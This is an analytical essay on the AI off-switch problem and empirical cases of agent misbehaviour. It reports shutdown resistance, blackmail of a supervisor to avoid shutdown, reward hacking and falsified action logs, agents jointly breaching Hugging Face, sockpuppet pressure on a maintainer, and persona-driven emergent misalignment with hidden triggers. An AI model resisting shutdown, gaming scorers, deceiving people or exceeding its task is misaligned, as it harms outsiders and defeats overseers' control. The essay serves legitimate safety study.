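Under the off-switch theorem, a machine unsure whether its plan is good for a person does best to propose the plan and let the person decide. This holds only if the person knows what is at stake and chooses correctly, and the machine has a sound idea of what people might want. There must also be only one person, whose preferences stay the same. Russell acknowledges such limits in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he says that, under certain conditions on the machine's starting beliefs, people are never worse off with a machine that solves an assistance game, which is a companion result. He also co-wrote two of the papers that do most to show what happens when the conditions fail.

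### People make mistakes

In Russell's hotel example, the booking is worth anything from −40 to +60 to the owner. If the owner always answers correctly, asking is worth 18 and booking at once is worth 10. Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, however much is at stake. Good bookings contribute 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, but they go ahead only with probability 1 − e. Bad ones contribute 0.4 × (−20) = −8, and they now go ahead with probability e. Asking is worth

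18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e,

which is more than 10 only if e is below about 31%.

A more confident assistant tolerates far less error. In Neth's example, the booking can be worth anything from −10 to +90. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so the assistant stops asking once the error rate e passes about 1.2%. Mishearing, lying or self-deception could easily produce that many wrong answers. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would book even after hearing a refusal, because there would still be a 16% chance that the owner wanted the hotel, and a wanted booking gains 45 on average while an unwanted one loses only 5.

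In Neth's model, the owner is wrong as often about important matters as about trivial ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used a model in which the person approves a plan with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how prone to error the person is. This person is nearly guessing when U is close to zero and almost always right when U is far from zero. Under this model, Neth's confident assistant would keep asking unless the owner was wrong more than about 8% of the time, because most of the mistakes would hardly matter. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this model of error unrealistic in most cases. It shows that, for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

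Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a machine should always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. That is sensible, but it means that people's control depends on the machine's estimate of their competence. *Human Control* (2023), a later analysis, makes a similar condition explicit. It proves that an assistance-game machine will never keep running when an attentive person would have stopped it, provided, among other things, that people never ask for a shutdown they don't need.

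Neth's main objection is that if people can err, designers must give the machine the right starting beliefs about human preferences. This is presumably as hard as describing those preferences correctly, which the off switch was supposed to make unnecessary. He uses Russell's example of a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky permanently orange. A machine confident that people would accept this might not ask them.

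A machine has more reason to ask its owner when the possible loss is larger. If an unwanted hotel booking meant an average loss of 300 instead of 5, Neth's assistant would keep asking until the owner's error rate reached about 43%. Similarly, a machine would have a strong reason to check whether people want an orange sky only if it gave enough weight to the possibility that they would hate it intensely. This supports Neth's claim that the machine's starting beliefs determine whether it checks.

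### The machine may be wrong about what people could want

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is the original name for assistance games), examines a simple programming error. A robot can take a safe action, worth 1 to the person, or a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which it is. In 10% of cases the programmers have got a sign wrong, so the robot counts the −50 as +54.

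The person can tell the robot which action to take, or order it to shut down, which has a payoff of 0. A faulty robot treats any order as evidence about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Since both values are larger than the other payoffs, 1 and 0, no order can change its choice. In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, the person loses 50. This lowers the expected value of using the robot by 2.5, and because the person can never gain more than 2, the robot isn't worth having.

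Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order. The person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty robot will take any route it can find that avoids the point where people can stop it. A large reward for shutting down would stop even the sound robots from working, so the programmers might instead set the reward equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down. The robot would then keep the switch if avoiding it took a little effort, but not if it had some small use for the switch's parts.

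Smitha Milli, Russell and their colleagues proposed a test for this kind of fault. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model of the person predicts the orders. If the model predicts badly, the robot keeps obeying. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose software mistakes two different actions for one. Each time, it correctly predicts that the person will choose "that action", so it passes the test, and then it performs the wrong one. If the right one was shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to stop.

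Carey argues that an off switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the machine working correctly, because it exists for cases in which everything else has gone wrong. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks designers could build this into an assistance game. If so, his result is more a reason to add safeguards besides uncertainty than an objection to Russell's approach.

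### The machine may decide that it has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded, developed this warning into a general objection.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that thinks three goals are equally likely to be the right one. It starts pursuing one, sees people running for the off switch, and concludes that the right goal must be one of the other two. Suppose that fully achieving the right goal is worth 1, achieving the wrong one is worth 0, and people left to themselves would achieve 0.7. Guessing between the two remaining goals is worth only 0.5, so letting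 people switch it off is better than guessing. But the AI could also prevent the shutdown, study people until it had identified the right goal, and then pursue it, achieving a value close to 1. Designers couldn't fix this by making human behaviour uninformative, because the AI would then have no reason to defer to people.

If the AI learned what people want, being unable to stop it would matter much less. The danger is that none of its three goals is right. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, describes an AI that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. After it asks people for their favourite colour, it no longer needs them.

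Russell replied that such an AI must have started by giving zero probability to everything except paperclips in three colours, which should never happen. If its starting beliefs give the truth some probability, evidence can lead it to the truth, and until then it will act cautiously and ask permission. People might also object to being observed, for example if the machine blocks a railway line to do it, which gives the machine a reason to ask about that too. Russell added that a machine whose final goal gave people 99.9% of the value possible for them would probably still serve them far better than their own efforts would.

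Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning well before it is certain, once it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of getting it. From then on, it maximises the average over the remaining possibilities. He expects that average to be disastrously far from human values under any learning rule people now know how to write. Russell's 99.9% also describes how well people end up, which is the point in dispute, because a small error in describing what they want can still cause a large loss.

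The machine must not rule out a person's true preferences, but that may not be enough for it to learn them. Suppose a man says he wants to stop smoking but buys cigarettes every day. He may value smoking more than he admits, or he may value stopping and keep failing. A thousand more purchases would fit both explanations. To tell them apart, the machine needs an account of how people's behaviour departs from what they want, and someone has to supply it. The blog post makes the same point with its writer's own day of rewriting the article, which may not reveal a preference for deleting paragraphs.

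Russell argues that programmers could correctly specify how a machine should learn human preferences even if they can't specify the preferences themselves. In the same way, nobody can find the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head, but a programmer can write an algorithm that finds it and prove that the algorithm is correct. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than a full description of them. But a machine with the wrong rule would resist correction, much as a machine with the wrong fixed goal would. A machine's uncertainty about human preferences therefore gives people time to correct it only while it still expects to learn something from them.

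### The person may know less than the machine

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper with Russell among its authors, consider what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't. Their user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

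| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. The pair can raise that average to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So an assistant that shares the user's goals exactly, and works for a perfectly rational user, still has reason to bypass the off switch.

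The assistant could fix this by telling the user which code it has. The user could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But partial measures can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, giving the user more precise information does this even though it raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can have the same effect.

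These bypasses benefit the user on average, so they aren't failures of the assistant's goal. But a user who sees an assistant act without asking can't easily tell whether it had a good reason. Garber and colleagues also consider users who ignore what an assistant's decision to ask reveals about what it knows. Telling such users more can lead them to make worse choices, which can give the assistant a reason to keep them less informed. A superintelligence would probably know much that it couldn't explain to its users in the time available, so the condition that makes waiting safe would be hardest to meet in the case Russell most wants to cover.

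### Preferences can change, and a machine can change them

In a standard assistance game, the person's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, lets those preferences change. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but an AI system that chooses what he sees could make him a believer. The first conspiracy theory it shows him is worth −100 by the standards he has at the time, and each later one is worth 100 to him because he now believes. Over ten steps, a system that adds up his satisfaction as he experiences it gets −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by converting him, although he would have objected beforehand.

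The system could instead judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. This protects him if he initially dislikes conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them, the system will never stop showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They suggest that a therapy chatbot built the same way might encourage a client's unhealthy habits of thought because he endorsed them when treatment began.

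"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences change, and finds that each either rewards some kinds of undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. We can't tell from the numbers in Bob's case which kind of influence is bad, because the same numbers could describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them. Changing preferences also make the off switch a weaker safeguard, because a machine that can change what its owner wants can make the owner more likely to approve of what it does.

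Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. That is a reason to hope that machines will behave acceptably, but it falls far short of proving that they will be beneficial.

### People disagree

Suppose a plan would make Ann worse off by 10 and Ben better off by 30, and only Ann can reach the off switch. She will stop the plan, and a machine that works for her alone has reason to let her. But a machine that works for both of them values the plan at 20, so it has reason to bypass her switch. The off-switch theorem extends to several people only if the person at the switch makes the choice that all of them together would want.

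Even the figure of 20 is open to doubt, because Ben's choices would be the same if every number on his scale were a tenth as large. The plan would then be worth 3 to him and −7 overall. Watching Ann and Ben can't show how many of her units equal one of his, so somebody has to decide. Russell lists such comparisons among the open problems of his approach, along with goods that people value partly because others have less of them, and the preferences of evil people. The economist John Harsanyi suggested leaving malicious preferences out of the sum. A designer who took his advice would have to decide which preferences count as malicious and change Russell's first principle, under which the machine satisfies human preferences whatever they are.

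Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences represent human values poorly, and that AI systems should instead be aligned with standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. Under a rule that patients must consent to surgery, for instance, a patient may refuse, and nobody has to measure anyone's utility. But such rules, like contracts, leave gaps, so a machine would still need some way to judge what they require in cases nobody foresaw.

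### From the theorem to a trained network

The theorem describes an agent that maximises a person's payoff and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Even an agent designed to do this could only approximate it, because exact updating is computationally intractable for complicated problems. Neth argues that this matters because an agent that thinks it might misinterpret new evidence can have good reason to avoid that evidence, and so has less reason to ask the person. He sees a dilemma for anyone who wants provably beneficial machines, since strong assumptions give useful theorems about agents that may never exist, while assumptions weak enough to cover real machines prove very little. He does not object to the broader idea of teaching machines over time what people want.

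The neural networks behind today's leading systems contain nothing that obviously corresponds to a probability for each thing people might want. In the 2022 exchange, Russell objected that this difficulty applies only to deep learning. Future systems might combine neural networks with parts that engineers program directly, as AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible moves. Yudkowsky replied that such programs pursue simple goals in worlds their programmers fully understand, such as a Go board. Nobody knows how to make one pursue actual paperclips rather than whatever makes a camera image look like paperclips.

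AssistanceZero, the house-building assistant, and REVOIR, the program that decides when to ask a question, both use the approach Russell suggested. Their uncertainty is explicit, so engineers can inspect it. But AssistanceZero has only had to learn about houses made of blocks, and REVOIR's estimates of what a user might mean are only as good as the language model that supplies them.

Developers could also train an ordinary chatbot to ask permission before it deletes a user's files. But the theorem applies only if the chatbot asks because it is uncertain what the user wants, not just because training rewarded asking.

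## Do today's AI systems behave as the arguments predict?

Bostrom and Russell wrote mostly about machines that nobody had built. AI agents now work on tasks for hours or days at a time, so researchers can compare parts of the argument with what these agents do. If the argument is right, an agent with an ordinary task should sometimes harm people as a by-product and sometimes resist interruption without being told to. Both tendencies should grow as agents become more capable, unless developers counteract them.

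Such behaviour can have other causes, such as unclear instructions or the system treating the situation as a game. Researchers often look for the cause in a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working out what to do. This text is usually the best evidence of why the model acted as it did, but it may omit or misstate what determined the model's choices.

### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy objective in a way the designers didn't want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about a decade earlier that learned to play a boat-racing game but circled to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race.

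Language models do this too. In 2025, METR tested OpenAI's o3 model on a set of AI research tasks and caught it cheating in 39 of 128 attempts, for example by tampering with the timer that measured how fast its program ran. On a larger set of software tasks, METR caught it in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. The model could usually see the scoring code in the research tasks, which may explain much of the difference.

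The cheating has since become more elaborate. OpenAI describes an agent whose task was to recreate a software package. It found a weakness in the testing system, copied the original package and submitted the copy for a high reward. Its chain of thought included a brief question about whether this was allowed, followed by the conclusion "We just need solve. Fine." OpenAI also found that such complex cheating became more common during one training run, and that the training reinforced it.

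This cheating is good evidence for Russell's premise that people fail to state their objectives completely. The developers wanted a working program but rewarded whatever passed the test. It is weaker evidence for Bostrom's argument, because an agent can cheat on one task without a goal that lasts beyond it.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

In June 2025, Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a study that tested 16 models from several developers in invented office situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known one, in which Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs.

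If the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning, this is instrumental hostility. The model threatens the supervisor because the supervisor is in its way, much as the burglar ties up the watchman. But the researchers put the affair in the emails and left the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown. The 96% rate therefore comes from a situation designed to encourage blackmail, and we can't use it to estimate how often an AI office assistant would blackmail anyone.

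The models may also have suspected a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was a test. One explanation is that models behave better when they think they are being tested, which would mean that tests underestimate the danger. But the statements may not reflect what the model had concluded, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

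In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming to experiments in the 1970s that tried to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily and relied too much on anecdotes, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. A transcript can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not why it did so or how often it would. Researchers can test possible explanations by changing one detail of the scenario at a time. For example, if a model still resorted to blackmail when nobody planned to shut it down, self-preservation would be a poor explanation.

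### Will a model let people switch it off?

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested resistance to shutdown more directly. Thorstad describes the experiment, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, as the most comprehensive so far. The researchers asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems and fetch each new one with a command. Partway through, a message warned the model that using the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems.

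The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs under a clearer instruction to shut down even if that interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

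Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the models were simply unsure which instruction mattered more. When the team told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen and that it took priority, the resistance disappeared. The models complied even when they learned that a more capable system would replace them and that they would be wiped. They also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no failures in 1,000 runs, which makes a true failure rate above about 0.3% unlikely.

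These results are evidence against the models wanting to survive for its own sake, so they give little support to Russell's remark that AI systems have a very strong self-preservation instinct. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such an instinct. The models resisted while they still had a task to finish, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, and complied once they had finished it.

Unlike Bostrom's maximiser, the models easily changed their behaviour in response to a one-sentence instruction. An agent with one fixed goal would treat an order to shut down as an obstacle, however clearly it was worded, but for these models the order was one of the instructions they were trying to follow. That is reassuring as long as somebody remembers to give the order, but a user who wants a long task done will rarely think to rule out every action that would be useful for the task but unacceptable.

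Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer from the experiment that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, the study used a single kind of task, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the researchers added a plain instruction. He is right that the experiment does not support most of that inference. But his point about Grok 4 applies only to runs with the instruction. Without it, models from two companies resisted in most runs.

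### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack is harder to dismiss as contrived, because nobody designed the test to produce it. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

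Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the weakness the agent had to use could not lead to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from those 198.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They gained control of some of its servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

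Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They began looking for ways to deceive it and hoped that data held by Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.

Wijk and colleagues used AI models to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and about 60% mainly wanted to understand it or get access to its code. About another 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

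The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained a flag, so they could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not raise their scores. Bostrom describes an agent that has made 32 paperclips but keeps acquiring equipment to be surer that it has succeeded. To an outsider, that agent makes a similar mistake. The ExploitGym agents had a more definite reason for doubt, but they also did serious harm to other people in order to become more certain of success.

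Other parts of the episode fit the instrumental convergence thesis. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, which could help with many tasks. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and, without being told to, began gathering access and information that might be useful to the group.

Self-preservation was much less evident. Some agents risked their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to give the others information about the scorer. They had often concluded that their chance of success was close to zero. This is compatible with Bostrom's view that software may have more reason to protect its goal than its existence. However, the agents had different tasks, and many wrote that they wanted to help their "peers", so a fixed goal of solving one task does not explain everything they did.

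#### Did the agents care about the people they harmed?

The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." As Bostrom described, an AI can understand what people want without acting on it. In Thorstad's earlier test, GPT-4o refused a hypothetical request to give people tumours, whereas these agents recognised a real violation and most still took part.

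OpenAI quotes some agents that refused to take part because the attack was unethical. When another agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, a second agent vetoed the plan because it would manipulate a real person, and the first respected the veto. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

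Concern for outsiders therefore had some influence on the agents, but they usually put the task first. This is close to indifference, which allows other people's interests a very small weight. The same agents might have given more weight to a worse harm, such as injury or death. The investigation did not examine whether they would have gone further.

The agents showed little sign of malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. The agents did practise falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer and seldom reasoned about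 deceiving people.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove confidential information. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used AI models to read much of them. They could not run their own tests on the internal research model that carried out most of the attack. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

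The proportion of agents that misbehaved depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, but that total includes agents that never found the message board and so had no opportunity to join the attack. The 90% figure avoids that problem, but many of the agents on the board were already looking for ways to cheat, so they were not a representative sample.

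### Fake identities in a British test

A second incident came to light that summer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in ten of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

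In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the incident caused harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of the task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls conduct like this "genie behavior", which recalls Russell's comparison with King Midas. AISI had asked for a solution but had not told the agent to leave real people alone, because the need for such an instruction had not been clear.

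The test was unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If an agent took the maintainer for a character in an exercise, that would be a dangerous mistake, but its conduct would be much weaker evidence about whether it cared about people.

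Most of the runs went as AISI intended, and most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

### Does the behaviour grow with capability?

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (about 3%), and the other five models did so in none of their 44. In Palisade's experiment, the three most capable models resisted shutdown the most. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents both rose during a training run.

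All this fits the prediction, but capability may not be the cause. The most capable models have often had the most training on long, difficult tasks, which rewards persistence. OpenAI names persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of the main causes of the Hugging Face attack. It also suspects that the agents learned to communicate without permission because it had trained them to work in teams. If so, the behaviour comes at least partly from what developers choose to reward, which they could change. OpenAI now rewards agents for recognising an impossible task and stopping safely.

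More capable systems can cause more harm even if their goals get no worse. A weaker model with the same attitude to the software maintainer might never have thought of inventing several people to persuade him, or might have done it badly. Russell makes the same point about errors in the objective, and it doesn't require any growing desire for power.

A model's behavior also depends heavily on the conditions it runs in. In an evaluation that OpenAI designed after the attack, models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. If an agent compromised infrastructure in 10% of research runs and 0.1% of ordinary ones, a user would be very unlikely to see it happen, but a million ordinary runs would still produce about a thousand cases.

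In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its model as "low". This rating is compatible with these incidents, since a model can misbehave occasionally in tests and still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic was judging its own product. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", as does one of the outside investigators in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

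### Do recommendation algorithms manipulate people?

Russell's present-day example is social media algorithms, which he thinks get more clicks by making users more predictable. Several field experiments have since tested whether these algorithms affect people at all.

During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. After three months, these users had spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation. Three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of use.

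In a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 American users of X, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks moved people's political opinions somewhat to the right. Switching the algorithm off didn't move opinions comparably to the left, perhaps because users kept following the activists they had found through it. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days before the 2024 US election. People who saw fewer posts expressing hostility to political opponents felt warmer towards the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale.

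Feeds can change people's opinions and feelings, though the effects vary and some are small. Russell makes the stronger claim that an algorithm makes people's tastes more predictable, and has learned to do this because it brings more clicks later. None of these experiments tested that claim. Piccardi and colleagues chose the new order of posts themselves, so their result shows how a feed can affect people, not what an algorithm has learned to do. The shift to the right on X also doesn't show that people became easier to predict.

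An algorithm's incentive to manipulate people depends on how far into the future its objective extends. Suppose a user clicks on cat videos half the time. The same user clicks on conspiracy videos 20% of the time for the first three days and 80% of the time after that, having acquired a taste for them. With one video a day for ten days, cat videos get 5 clicks on average and conspiracy videos get 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.2. An algorithm that maximises the chance of the next click will show cat videos, but one that maximises clicks over the ten days has an incentive to show conspiracy videos and change the user's taste.

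A platform could test Russell's claim by training one algorithm to maximize clicks over the long term and another to maximize only the next click, then assigning users to them at random. If he is right, the long-term algorithm should get fewer clicks at first, and its users should become more predictable than the others. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that an algorithm trained to maximize the next click can change people by accident, and that its objective does not penalize those changes. Any resulting harm would come from an incomplete objective and would not show that the algorithm had learned to manipulate anyone.

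## Could AI systems become hostile instead of indifferent?

Bostrom's warning against expecting human motives in artificial minds suits a machine that engineers build from scratch, but a language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including war propaganda, boasts about revenge and a century of stories about murderous robots. A model might pick up cruelty from this writing, which a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to develop. The model could then harm people out of malice, even when they were not in its way.

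### Insecure code and praise for Nazis

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow field could change its behaviour in many others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for programming help with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

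Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, which had no such effect. They trained a third group of models on the same insecure code, but in these examples the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models also seemed normal. Betley and colleagues suggested that the first model had changed because its examples implied an assistant with bad intentions, whereas a teacher's request gave an innocent reason for the same code.

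Later experiments complicate this finding. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates of about 2–5% after training on insecure code and 4.5–7% after training on the classroom version, compared with none before training. The margins of error are wide, but the results show no sign that the innocent reason for the code reduced misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 behaved normally on ordinary questions after the classroom training, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question looked like a request for teaching materials.

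### Villains in the training data

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on wrong advice in any of these subjects made models broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

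To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They searched 2.1 million features for ones that became more active after the bad training. The feature that most strongly influenced misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm.

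Wang and colleagues think that a model trained on human text learns to imitate many characters. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters most likely to give it, and those characters have other bad habits. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the assistant is decent and a 1% probability that it is a villain. A decent assistant would supply insecure code without warning 1% of the time, and a villain 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one example of such code raises the probability of a villain from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. A network doesn't literally do this calculation, but training may have a similar effect.

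Another experiment by Betley and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The Hitler answers used an unusual format. When the researchers later asked the model its name in that format, it identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time, and it gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. The model seems to have linked the answers to Hitler and adopted the rest of his character.

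In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such characters. They found similar features in four openly available models and searched a million web documents for text connected with those features. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and agents that do harm. Strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

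*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. But Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had this training, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The loss of safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Repairs that work and repairs that hide the problem

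Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment easy to reverse. After further training on just 120 examples of secure code, their misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time, because of a single doubtful answer. Training on 120 examples of good health advice instead brought the rate down to 0.5%.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that a repair can also hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of normal questions, but to 25% when told to format its answers as Python code. The figures for GPT-4.1 were about 2% and 43%. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well towards users who said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were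 misaligned when users said they were bored on a fishing trip.

Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 good examples, the rate of this behaviour in the Python format was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate for normal questions. Developers can evidently remove most of the behaviour, but a clean result on ordinary questions doesn't prove they have removed it.

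### From cheating to sabotage

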